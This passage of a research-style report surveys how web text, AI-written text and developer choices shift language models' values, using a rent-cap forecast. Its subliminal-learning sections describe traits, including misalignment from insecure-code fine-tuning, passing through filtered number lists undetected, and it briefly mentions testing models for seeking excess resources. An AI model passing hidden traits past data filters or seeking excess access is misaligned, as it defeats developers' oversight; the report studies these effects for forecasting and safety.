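| 90% | 45 | 12.2 | 6.2 |

If k is below 1, the lean has a limit even when AI writes all the text. For k = 0.7 and b = 5, the limit is 5 / (1 − 0.7), or about 17 points.

At today's AI-written share of roughly 24%, the choice of k hardly matters, because the excess is only about 1.5 points, far below the default noise floor of 8. The loop affects a forecast much only if models add far more than 5 points or AI writes most of the text on the topic. A forecaster can estimate b by comparing AI-written pages about rents with the older text that trained the models. The value of b may be negative and will differ between topics.

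### Growth in GPT-2

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, found that a political lean grew in GPT-2. They fine-tuned it on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. As in Shumailov and colleagues' main experiment, each later model trained only on its predecessor's continuations of the articles. A classifier rated 53.7% of the first fine-tuned model's articles as right-leaning. The share peaked at 67.6% six generations later and then levelled off.

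Before GPT-2 had any fine-tuning, the classifier already rated 46.8% of its articles as right-leaning and only about 5% as left-leaning. By the tenth generation the text was largely incoherent, so the classifier was rating articles quite unlike those it was trained on.

The rightward lean did not grow when human text stayed in the mix. The original rise of 13.9 points over six rounds implies an added lean of about 2.3 points per round. At that rate, with 10% human articles in every round, the right-leaning share would stay near 54% under the linear model. With no added lean, it would fall to about 40% by the tenth round. Wang and colleagues measured 41.9%, so the added lean seems to have almost disappeared. Much of the original growth may have come from the breakdown of the text.

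Wang and colleagues argue instead that a lean can grow without any such breakdown. In another experiment, they started from centrist articles only and again kept 10% of them in every round. The text stayed readable, but the centrist share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. However, this rise brought the model closer to its human text, which was all centrist. Under the linear model, the share would rise from 73% to about 90% in ten rounds even with no added lean.

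Their other evidence comes from the network's weights. Of 9,216 neurons, the weights of 3,243 changed along with the political lean and those of 1,033 with text quality. The groups shared 389 neurons, close to the 364 expected if they were unrelated. This supports the view that lean and quality change through separate processes, but the evidence is a correlation across versions of one small model.

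### When a lean shrinks or changes sides

The human text that models train on can determine which way their political lean shifts. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on tweets by US senators, mixing left-wing and right-wing tweets in five proportions. Over 20 generations, each new model learned from a pool of earlier models' tweets and human ones. With the most one-sided mixes, the models' tweets became milder. With a moderately left-wing mix, they moved further left, and with a moderately right-wing mix, they ended up left of centre.

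The results fit a k below 1 better than a constant added lean, which would push every mix in the same direction. With k below 1, models pull text towards a fixed stance of their own. If that stance is slightly left of neutral, strongly partisan tweets on both sides become milder as they approach it, mildly left-wing tweets move further left, and mildly right-wing ones cross the centre. Most of the movement came from neutral tweets replacing extreme ones.

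There is a theoretical reason to expect this. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* compares models learning from earlier models to people passing down a culture. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, summarise its main result as a proof that repeated training strengthens the biases in a model's prior (the tendencies it has before it sees the new text). A forecaster therefore needs to know which position on rents current models favour when the text gives them little guidance, because the loop would pull public text towards that position.

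The pull may also differ between parts of the web. Kovač and colleagues trained models on a mix of Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia text and had them write in all three styles. They looked for properties of the human text that predicted how much quality and variety the models' writing lost. Of 21 significant relationships, only 3 linked the human text on one platform to the models' writing in the style of another. They didn't repeat this test for political lean. If political lean is also mostly separate between platforms, AI-written shop pages would have little effect on the arguments a model learns from forums, and the forecaster should measure *a* for each kind of site.

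### Traits that persist or fade

Roe and colleagues ran the broadest test. They gave models one of seven traits, then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. The traits included sycophancy, misanthropy, superstitious optimism, and pessimism about Nvidia's shares. Another model scored each trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as growing if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait.

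For three of the traits, the models wrote free-form documents, the format closest to web pages. Only 12 of 270 trials showed growth. In the rest, the trait faded or stayed about the same. In the examples of growth that Roe and colleagues highlight, it appeared with 30 documents per cycle and disappeared with 50. When models learned from chat answers instead, larger training sets could preserve a trait for at least 20 cycles but did not strengthen it.

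Traits rarely grew in the chat experiments, and when they did, small changes to the setup could stop the growth. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model trained on 24 examples but faded when it trained on 26. It did not grow in any of ten repeats with new random seeds, and sycophancy grew in only five of ten. Growth also usually made the writing worse. The most superstitious model answered almost entirely in emojis, which a developer would notice before release.

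These experiments used no fresh human text, so a constant added lean with k = 1 would have raised a trait in every cycle. Most trials rule out a large effect, but not a small one. For example, an added lean of 2 points per cycle would raise a score by 10 points in five cycles and wouldn't count as growth. The experiments also used small fine-tuning sets and only 12 test questions per trait, so they are limited evidence about full pretraining.

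Traits did grow reliably under continual preference training. In each cycle, Roe and colleagues trained the latest model to prefer its own recent answers to the original model's. The next cycle started from the newly trained model, so each cycle moved it further from the original. Trait scores rose across a wide range of settings, and the answers often stayed coherent, though sentences became much shorter. When every cycle restarted from the original model, the growth almost always disappeared.

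This kind of growth takes place within a developer's own training and doesn't require any AI-written web pages.

### Social bias under repeated training

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) report more consistent growth. They continued pretraining a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 27,752 human-written professional biographies, balanced across 28 occupations. In each of five rounds, the model then generated new biographies and was trained on them. In one version of the experiment, it continued human-written biographies from their first 30 tokens. In the other, it generated whole biographies from three human-written examples.

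The occupation gap in the table measures how much the model's rate of recognising the right occupation differs between men's and women's biographies. For both bias scores, a higher number means more bias. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25%.

| Training text | Occupation gap | Broader social bias score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies | 13.2 | 0.51 | 42.1% |
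| Completed openings, round 1 | 15.8 | 0.65 | 42.0% |
| Completed openings, round 5 | 19.4 | 1.02 | 32.1% |
| Whole biographies, round 1 | 16.4 | 0.51 | 40.6% |
| Whole biographies, round 5 | 13.5 | 0.71 | 24.6% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. The first round supports this conclusion, since the occupation gap widened while general knowledge barely changed, but later rounds support it less because general knowledge declined too. They also note that perplexity kept improving, but they measured it on each round's own training text. Generated text is usually easier for models to predict, so perplexity could improve while the model got worse.

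When the model wrote whole biographies, the occupation gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and then fell almost to where it began. By then the model was scoring close to chance on the knowledge test, so the narrower gap probably reflects lost ability. On a separate test of gender stereotypes, the model chose the stereotyped sentence about as often after five rounds as before.

These results don't directly contradict those of Roe and colleagues. Proskurina and colleagues studied associations the model had learned in pretraining, such as "nurse" with women, whereas Roe and colleagues added traits by fine-tuning. Repeated training may strengthen pretrained associations more easily. But the table comes from a very small model that trained repeatedly on its own output, with no new human biographies beyond the openings and examples. A forecaster could use it as a reason to test for stereotypes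 separately, but not as an estimate of b for a policy question.

### Traits carried by unrelated text

In all of these experiments, a reader could find the trait in the text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that a trait can also pass through unrelated text, which they call subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out everything except correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on the lists. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

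More worrying traits passed on in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it behave badly in general, and then had it write lists of numbers. They removed 34 numbers with negative associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the control students. The model's correct solutions to school mathematics problems also transmitted the behaviour.

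Showing a model the numbers in a prompt had no such effect, so the student does not seem to read a hidden message. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the transfer. If a teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher takes one small training step, then training the student to imitate any of the teacher's output moves the student's weights in a similar direction to the teacher's step. Training the student to match the teacher's numbers therefore also moves it towards the teacher's preference for owls.

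*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the same process in terms of a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal activity that produces a trait when researchers add it. Traits that researchers could not produce this way, such as a love of raccoons, did not pass to student models.

### The dispute over fine-tuning

Researchers disagree about whether subliminal learning depends on LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at medium LoRA ranks (the rank limits how many independent directions the weight changes can take) and disappeared when they updated all the weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf 8.9% of the time before training. After training, it named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the standing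 instruction used in training and 12.9% without it.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) attributes the peak at medium ranks to poorly chosen learning rates. When the researchers tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer fell steadily as rank rose. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. Penalising large weight changes restored transfer at high ranks, as did training on a larger number of distinct examples. The researchers conclude that anything that favours simple changes to the model can strengthen transfer, with or without LoRA.

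They have the stronger case, because they tuned each method separately and produced the effect in several ways. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also observed transfer in a small model when they updated all its weights. The disagreement matters less in practice than it might seem, since Feng and colleagues agree that full fine-tuning needs far more data. Pretraining uses far more data, so the lack of transfer in small full fine-tuning runs is little reassurance about web-scale training.

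### Whether hidden traits cross between generations

For public text, whether the teacher and student share a starting point matters more than the fine-tuning method. Cloud and colleagues found that traits transferred reliably only between models with the same or closely matched starting points. Developers usually pretrain a new generation from fresh random weights, so its starting point differs from those of the models that wrote the web pages it learns from.

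Tang and colleagues found transfer between different models too, but it was much weaker. They compared students of biased teachers with control students trained on numbers from unbiased models:

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
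| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The medians leave out the runs that did not beat the controls, so the typical effect between different models is smaller still. A learned skill also transferred poorly between different models. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on a better-counting teacher's answers to unrelated requests improved its accuracy at counting letters from about 27% to 59.8% in one set-up. But a student with a different base model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

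Ordinary prose may carry traits between models more easily than numbers do. Feng and colleagues describe experiments on "phantom transfer", in which a teacher model told to favour something, such as the United Kingdom, answers everyday requests. Even after filters removed every answer that mentioned it, the remaining answers could pass the preference to other model families. Later work found subtle traces of the preference in those answers, which people and models could often identify. A forecaster should therefore estimate b from the tone and emphasis of AI-written pages as well as their stated opinions.

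The trait that grows most in a student model may not be its teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that another trait of the same kind grew more than the teacher's in 75.3% of 900 cases. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could make its student favour green more strongly than emerald. All their teachers and students shared a starting point. If something similar happens with policy views, a model that learns from text favouring rent caps might shift more on tenants' rights than on rent caps.

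A forecaster working with public text can reasonably set the subliminal effect to zero and widen the forecast range slightly. The effect matters more when a developer deliberately trains a model on the output of a closely related model.

### Readers who become writers

The linear model treats the human share as fixed, but people who use chatbots also write public text. Suppose that people's views move a fraction p of the way from what they would otherwise have been to the models' position. In the long run, this has the same effect as raising the AI-written fraction from a to

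**q = a + (1 − a) × p**

If AI writes 25% of the text and p is 10%, then q is 32.5%. With b = 5 and k = 1, the long-run excess rises from 1.7 to 2.4 points. p would be 10% if, for example, 30% of writers consulted a model about rents and moved a third of the way towards its view. Their text would pass AI detectors, so surveys of AI-written pages would miss this part of the loop.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that such a loop could fix a whole population on a false belief. In their mathematical model, people repeatedly estimate an unknown quantity, such as the effect of a cap on the supply of homes. Each person combines private evidence with the answer of a shared AI system that has learned from everyone's views. People treat this answer as independent evidence, although it partly reflects their own earlier views, so the group keeps counting the same evidence.

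The outcome depends on trust. Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI system gives each person's view, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the system's view, where 1 means as much weight as their own. The group settles on a false answer if

**(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1**

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. The weight given to each person usually falls as the group grows, so even a billion users are not certain to become locked in. The model also leaves out fact-checking and conversations between people.

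Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process with 100 agents that consulted an authority, using GPT-4.1 nano for both the agents and the authority. The agents debated four topics from a Reddit forum, and on each topic their views converged near one end of the scale. The simulation shows that the loop can produce agreement, but its direction and strength may just reflect how GPT-4.1 nano responds to a summary of other opinions.

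Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users is more relevant but less clear. They used a dataset of 837,989 conversations from a site that gave people free access to ChatGPT, and measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in the messages. Variety began to fall faster, or rise more slowly, after each of three model updates. Over the whole period, however, it fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

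The updates were versions within the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families, so new public text may have had little to do with the changes. People might also have started using the site for different tasks. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. It concerns variety rather than the direction of people's views, so it can't provide a value for p.

A forecaster could look for this influence in a fixed panel of websites whose authors write their own text. If models are changing those authors' views, the text should move towards the models' position on rents. It should move less on topics where models are neutral, and less among authors who rarely use models.

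## Allowing for what developers do to the data and the model

Developers adjust both the data they take from the web and the model they train on it. If newspapers disappear from new crawls, for example, a developer can repeat older articles, have a model rewrite other pages, or train the finished model to answer questions about rents in a particular way. Forecasting the next model's values therefore requires forecasting these choices.

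Outsiders often know little about what developers do to their data and models. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, part of an index of AI companies' openness, gives Meta zero on whether it names its largest public datasets. Meta described the roughly 40 trillion tokens used to train Llama 4 Scout only as a mix of public data, licensed data and information from its own products. Most of the detailed evidence comes from smaller developers who publish their methods.

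### Quality filters

A quality filter needs examples of good writing, and the choice of examples favours some authors over others. CCNet, an early pipeline for Common Crawl, scored pages by how closely they resembled Wikipedia. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), filters trained on Wikipedia and similar collections tend to favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas, and CCNet's method also removes minority dialects. *Data Caricatures* (2025) notes that the banned-word list used to build the C4 training set removes a disproportionate amount of African American Language. Some newer pipelines use a model to score pages against a written definition of quality, which a developer can change by editing a paragraph.

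Quality filters often select by topic too. For *Curió-Edu 7B* (2025), a Portuguese model, the developers started with a web corpus of 120 billion tokens and kept only the documents that scored high for educational or scientific content, about 10 billion tokens. A newspaper column about rents in Lisbon would probably have been removed.

Filtering changes the mix of sources much as crawler blocks do, so the earlier formula for the collected share also gives a group's share of the training text. In this version, w becomes the group's collected share and r becomes m, the average number of times the group's text appears in the training set.

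Suppose local newspapers supply 20% of the collected text on rents, and that 40% of their passages favour a cap, compared with 60% of other passages. The table shows three possible filters:

| Filter | Newspapers' training share | Average support for a cap | Rise if the newspapers vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats all text alike | 20% | 56% | 4 points |
| Favours other text (m = 0.5 for newspapers, 1.5 for the rest) | 8% | 58.5% | 1.5 points |
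| Favours newspapers (m = 1.5 for newspapers, 0.5 for the rest) | 43% | 51.4% | 8.6 points |

A filter can therefore weaken or strengthen the effect of losing a source. A filter that stays the same between generations causes no drift by itself, but a developer who switched from the second filter to the third would lower average support by 7 points even if the web stayed the same.

Real filters seem to change the strength of political stances more than their direction. Ceron and colleagues found that The Pile and RefinedWeb, the least curated of their four pretraining sets, differed significantly from Olmo 3's data on foreign policy and economic liberalism. But all the sets leaned the same way on each of the eight issues. The sets also draw on different sources and years, so filtering may not explain the differences.

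### Excluding and reweighting sources

A developer can also remove a source because of its politics. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages, built by the Latvian company Tilde. To keep out Russian state propaganda, Tilde first dropped web domains that were on blacklists of propaganda sites. Much anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western material remained. This is unsurprising, since Waight and colleagues found that most copies of Chinese state-coordinated text were on sites with no known link to the government.

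The team then sorted the remaining Russian documents into 200 clusters by topic and deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

Because of the filter, the model learns about those subjects mostly from text in languages other than Russian. The clusters group text by topic, not opinion, so the filter probably also removed writing by exiled journalists and Russian critics of the war. A forecaster who predicted this model's view of the war from changes in the Russian web would be relying on text the model wasn't trained on. The benchmarks Bergmanis and colleagues report for the base model cover grammar, reading comprehension and exam knowledge, so the filter's effect on its political answers is unknown.

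Tilde's reweighting had the opposite effect on small languages. The team repeated text in these languages up to 2.5 times, which raised Latvian from 9.8 billion tokens to 22.9 billion. They also gave the languages roughly equal exposure in the first 7.5% of training and the last 25%. Text seen late in training tends to have more influence, so a Latvian newspaper probably affects this model far more than its share of the web suggests, and its closure would have a larger effect too.

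### Rewritten web text

Developers increasingly use synthetic data because good web text is running short. *BeyondWeb* (2025) distinguishes two ways of making it. A model can write documents from scratch, or it can rephrase web pages, which costs less and covers a wider range of subjects.

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the Trinity models, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. DatologyAI selected high-quality pages and had models rewrite them as question-and-answer pairs, in a more instructive tone, or more densely. Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens sampled from a mix of 20 trillion.

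If all the synthetic text went into that mix, it made up about 40%. If the other 60% were as AI-written as today's web, about 54% of the mix would be AI-written, more than twice the share on the web. In the earlier model of the feedback loop, with an added lean of 5 points and k = 0.7, this would increase the long-run excess from 1.4 points to 4.4. The true increase is probably smaller, because a model that rephrases an article against rent caps is likely to keep most of the argument, though it may drop the angry tone, the local detail or the quotation from a landlord.

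Rephrasing also slows the effect of changes in authorship. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) tested a method called SynPro on models of up to 2 billion parameters, giving each a tenth of the human text it would normally need. Rephrasing that text yielded 5.2 times as many effective tokens as repeating it. A developer who can get this much more from old pages needs fewer new ones, so articles from newspapers that closed years ago could influence models for longer.

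Researchers could measure how much rephrasing adds to a model's lean. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares models trained on ordinary web text with models whose training text was 33%, 67% or 100% synthetic. Asking such models the 40 questions about rents would show whether their answers shift as the synthetic share rises.

### Mid-training on chosen documents

Developers can also reduce the web's influence late in training. Sirovatka and colleagues gradually replaced general web text with more code, mathematics and science, so public argument made up less of the text at the stage when it probably had the most effect.

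A developer can also write documents for this stage that show the behaviour it wants. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a test with a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. All three copies then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

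On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies still differed in the expected order, though by less than in Tice and colleagues' experiment. The difference mostly disappeared in more realistic chats, where the two copies trained on extra documents scored about the same as each other and at least as high as the third. When the models worked as agents, average scores did not differ significantly. Further reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the choice of documents.

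This is a reason to treat the survival figure of 0.7 from Tice and colleagues as optimistic for models with long reasoning training. It also suggests that chosen documents mostly affect behavior close to what they cover. A developer who added balanced essays on rent caps might change how the model answers direct questions about rent caps without changing how it portrays a landlord in a story. The test used only about 340 million tokens of one kind of document, and other kinds may have broader effects.

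### Post-training

Example answers largely set the stances of the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models that Bhatia and colleagues tested, even though both sets of examples were meant to teach models to follow instructions. WildChat, a set of real conversations, made the models more neutral, while Alpaca, a synthetic set, made them more likely to support whatever position a question raised.

Bhatia and colleagues suggest that later preference tuning rarely changes these stances because the two answers in a standard pair usually differ in style and not in opinion. To test the explanation, they built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. The table shows how three training methods changed the small Llama model's probability of supporting immigration:

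| Method | Standard pairs | Pairs that prefer support |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| DPO | +0.02 | +0.53 |
| SimPO | +0.18 | +0.15 |

Only DPO, which learns directly from the pairs, responded strongly to the contrast. PPO penalises a model for moving away from its fine-tuned version, and the model moved further when the researchers weakened the penalty. The explanation therefore fits DPO well but not the other two methods.

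"Rarely" is also a little strong for forecasting. On climate change, SimPO with standard pairs raised the probability of support by 0.27, more than three times the default noise floor of 0.08. Training on example answers has the larger effect overall, but preference training can still produce a detectable shift that nobody intended.

Post-training can also strengthen the lean of public text. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3's example answers took a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining sets on five of eight policy issues, always in the same direction. For that model, a shift in the web's stance could be hard to detect because post-training pushes the same way.

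Forecasters can't yet reliably predict these changes from the post-training data alone. Simple methods compare the post-training examples with a model's internal representations of different values. They then rank the values by how much they should rise or fall, but don't estimate the size of any change. The rankings tend to beat chance, but the results are inconclusive because many values rise and fall with a model's general tendency to refuse requests.

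When a developer's published specification covers a disposition, its text probably predicts the next model's answers better than any web crawl does. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how each company wants its models to behave, and both companies train their models towards these descriptions. OpenAI has also used reinforcement learning to reward beneficial traits it selected, and reports that its models' scores on these traits rose substantially from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

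### Whether pretraining tendencies return

The case against relying on post-training is that a model may drift back towards its pretraining text. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity and compare a model's datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one. Similarly, a small amount of new training should disturb what a model learned from a small dataset more than what it learned from a large one:

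**dataset size × change in the model's fit to that dataset ≈ the same value for every dataset**

Under Ji and colleagues' theorem, if the pretraining set is 1,000 times as large as the post-training set, further fine-tuning should weaken the effect of post-training about 1,000 times as much as that of pretraining. But the theorem treats the model as if it had learned all the data together, whereas developers do post-training last, when text tends to have more influence. The theorem also assumes that the data is distributed in a particular way, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation.

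Researchers tested the idea by saving Llama models at three points during fine-tuning. Training a later version on an earlier version's answers gave a lower error than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the earlier answers may simply have been easier to predict.

Their other test is more persuasive. They fine-tuned two small models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on up to 2,000 negative or unsafe ones. The models with the most positive training started with the best scores, but their scores fell fastest and ended up lower than the others'. The negative examples explain why scores fell, but not why more positive training led to a lower final score. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in those with more pretraining. Researchers still use the idea, for example in *Continual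 Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026).

These experiments show what happens when someone trains a model against its earlier post-training. There is no reason to expect a released model to revert while its weights stay fixed. Elasticity matters more when a developer trains a model for another purpose, such as coding, after the training that shaped its views.

Evidence from reward models is more relevant to ordinary development. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on increasing numbers of preference pairs. Roughly 100,000 pairs removed most of the difference in how the two ranked words about achievement and words about relationships. Models built on Qwen still differed from both after that many pairs. A large difference also remained between two other developers' reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method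 was designed to preserve more of the base model.

Nobody had chosen those pairs to change how a model ranks "freedom" against "love". Liu and colleagues, by contrast, picked examples specifically to change a political preference, and they could shift it to almost any position. Pretraining tendencies therefore seem most likely to last where the developer isn't trying to change them.

### How habits pass between generations

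A habit can also persist because developers reuse a model's output. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, which the company noticed but did not find alarming. The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, and staff traced it to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore used the word about 78 times as often as other responses.

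Training for that personality had accidentally rewarded metaphors with creatures in them. The habit spread to ordinary answers, and some of the model's own outputs, including ones that mentioned goblins, then became examples for further fine-tuning. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often.

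An outside forecaster might have attributed this drift to public text, but OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly across its personalities. Staff could also search for the word "goblin", but no single word would reveal a shift in values such as growing sympathy for landlords.

Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that today's AI behaviour could persist in much more capable models. One route is data, because companies train new models on earlier models' successful answers and reasoning. Developers select those answers for being correct and can replace any that carry unwanted values, but Forethought argues that traits can still pass through filtered text, as experiments on subliminal learning and phantom transfer found.

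The other routes depend on what people do and expect. Rewriting a specification means getting many teams to agree again, and it replaces behaviour tested in billions of conversations with behaviour that might fail in unfamiliar ways. Customers build software that assumes a model will refuse certain requests. If the public has come to expect impartial answers, a company that dropped them would face protests. Forethought supports these points with reasoning and analogies, not measurements, so it is uncertain how strong these effects are. Still, they give forecasters reason to assume by default that a developer's specification will change little from one release to the next.

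Forethought accepts that developers should be able to overcome inertia in the data fairly easily when a behaviour is well defined and easy to notice, because they can write training examples against it. Broad attitudes are harder to change quickly. The goblin habit supports both points, since OpenAI knew how to remove it after finding the cause, but by then the habit had persisted through several releases.

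### Which dispositions developers will correct

Developers are most likely to correct a disposition that users can see, outsiders test and people argue about. The left–right lean of American models meets all three conditions. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left because of the training data available on the internet (404 Media, *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right*), and that it wanted to remove this bias. Experts told Axios that the effort seemed to be more about pleasing the political right than about neutrality (*Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows*, 2025). A forecast based only on web text would have missed this effort, whatever its motive.

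A model's dispositions are more likely to follow the training text if no one measures them. Examples include which housing policies the model mentions first, how it portrays landlords in fiction, which side it favours in a town dispute, and which views it favours in languages that few of the developer's staff can read. The loss of a minority view is especially easy to miss, because users don't complain about the absence of a view they never saw.

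For rent caps, the survival estimate depends on what the model is asked to do. A developer that trains for balance on disputed policies will probably keep the model's answer to "Should the town cap rents?" near the middle, whatever happens to local newspapers, so a forecaster should set survival close to zero for that question and predict the developer's target instead. Few developers are likely to check a short story about an eviction for its view of landlords, so the earlier range of 0.4 to 0.7 is still a reasonable start for the story.

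## Putting a forecast together and scoring it

The earlier estimates give a rough range for each step from public text to a released model, which is enough to calculate one forecast as an example. The inputs below are invented, though most fall within those ranges. Checking afterwards whether the forecast was right takes far more work than calculating it.

### The rent-cap forecast

The forecast target is the percentage of a model's answers that favour a rent cap. As in the earlier example, suppose news shrinks and support for a cap in human-written text rises from 54% to 58%, though no writer has changed position.

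| Step | Invented input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written text | News falls from 30% to 10% of passages | Support rises from 54% to 58% |
| AI-written text | Models trained on the old text add a lean of 5 points | 59% of these passages favour a cap |
| Whole corpus | AI writes 25% of it | 58.25%, a rise of 4.25 points |
| Base model | Sensitivity of 0.8 | A rise of 3.4 points |
| Released model | Survival of 0.2 to 0.7 | A rise of 0.7 to 2.4 points |

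The AI-written text adds only a quarter of a point to the shift that the loss of news would have caused alone. It leans towards caps, but the models that wrote it were trained on text that still included the newspapers.

If the AI-written share and the added lean stay the same and AI models pass on every shift in full, the corpus in the feedback model eventually ends up 5.7 points above where it began. With the sensitivity and survival values in the table, AI models pass on only 16% to 56% of a shift, and the rise levels off at 4.4 to 4.9 points. Most of the effect therefore occurs in the first generation.

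### Detecting a shift of one or two points

A model's answers vary by chance, so detecting a small shift takes many answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) defines the smallest detectable change as the one a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. The usual test would detect a shift of two standard errors only about half the time. By the 80% standard, detecting a shift of 2.4 points takes about 6,800 independent answers from each model, and detecting a shift of 0.7 points takes 80,000.

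Kaplan counts questions rather than answers because repeating the same few questions is no substitute for adding new ones. One of the tests had 30 questions, each worded six ways, and measured self-interest, meaning whether a model seeks more resources or access than its task needs. Where a model's answers were mixed, the smallest shift the 30 questions could detect was 6.5 to 11 points. Halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many questions, so detecting a shift of 2.4 points would take roughly 220 to 610 questions, and detecting one of 0.7 points would take roughly 2,600 to 7,100.

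These figures may be too low for a forecaster, since Kaplan compared versions of the same model, and two model generations probably differ more from question to question. A better judge model would not help much, because the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability, and most of the rest came from the tested models' randomness.

No number of questions removes the noise floor. Only more model lines can average it out:

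**model lines needed = (2.8 × standard deviation of changes / expected shift)²**

In the audit that supplied the default floor of 8 points, Fan and colleagues found a standard deviation of 7.5 points for changes in safety scores and 12.9 for fairness. With that much variation, detecting a 2.4-point shift would take about 75 to 225 model lines, each tested before and after the change in text. Detecting a 0.7-point shift would take at least 900, far more independent lines than exist.

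Commercial models are no steadier than the small ones Fan and colleagues tested. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores how consistently models treat contrasting political prompts. The score fell from 64.7% for GPT-5 to 52.1% for GPT-5.1 and 43.0% for GPT-5.2. For xAI's models, it rose from 50.5% for Grok 4 to 67.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, then fell to 48.4% for Grok 4.3. These releases were too close together for the models to have learned from much new public text, so the developers probably caused most of the changes.

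Different companies' models may also drift together, in which case they would count as fewer independent comparisons. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) compares the oldest and newest models in six families and finds that autonomy lost weight in five and equity gained weight in five. This is weak evidence, because six coin tosses land at least five on the same side 22% of the time, and comparing several values gives chance more opportunities to produce such a result. But if companies did change their post-training in similar ways, the effect would look the same as that of shared web text, and adding more companies would not separate the two.

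### Which input matters most

With survival at the middle of its range, 0.45, the forecast is a rise of 1.5 points. The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone:

| Input | Range tried | Forecast rise, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.7 to 2.4 |
| Sensitivity | 0.2 to 1 | 0.4 to 1.9 |
| Change in human-written text | 2 to 6 points | 1.0 to 2.1 |
| Lean that models add | 0 to 10 points | 1.1 to 2.0 |
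| AI-written share | 15% to 50% | 1.5 to 1.6 |

Survival matters most, followed closely by sensitivity. Sensitivity is easier to measure by experiment. Survival depends on post-training that most developers don't publish, and an estimate from one model may not apply to another. When Zhang and colleagues compared base models with their assistant versions, they found that post-training shifted values differently from model to model.

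The AI-written share hardly affects the forecast in this example, even though estimates from surveys of the web differ by a factor of two or more, because AI-written and human-written passages favour a cap at almost the same rate. If models added 20 points instead of 5, raising the AI-written share from 15% to 50% would lift the forecast from 2.3 points to 4.3.

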